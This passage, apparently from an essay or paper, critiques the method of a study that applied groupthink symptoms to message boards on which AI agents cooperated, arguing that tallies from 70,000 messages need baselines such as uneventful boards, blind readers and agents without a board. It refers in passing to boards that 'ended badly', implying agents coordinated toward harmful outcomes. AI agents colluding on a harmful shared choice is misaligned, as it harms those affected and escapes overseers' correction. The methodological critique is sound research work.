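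The size of the record makes the problem worse. Suppose one in a thousand ordinary messages looks like a symptom of groupthink. A reader of 70,000 messages would find 70 of these, an average of about nine for each of the eight symptoms. Chance alone would then satisfy Hensley and Griffin's strict rule, which required two examples of every symptom. Such a tally means little without a baseline, as with Esser and Lindoerfer's count for the Challenger launch.

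A useful comparison would include boards on which agents cooperated and nothing bad happened, and its readers would not know which boards had ended badly. It would also need agents given the same task but no board. Agents built on the same model might well make the same choice separately, as they do on exam questions, so only the agents without a board could show how many of the 700 needed any persuading.
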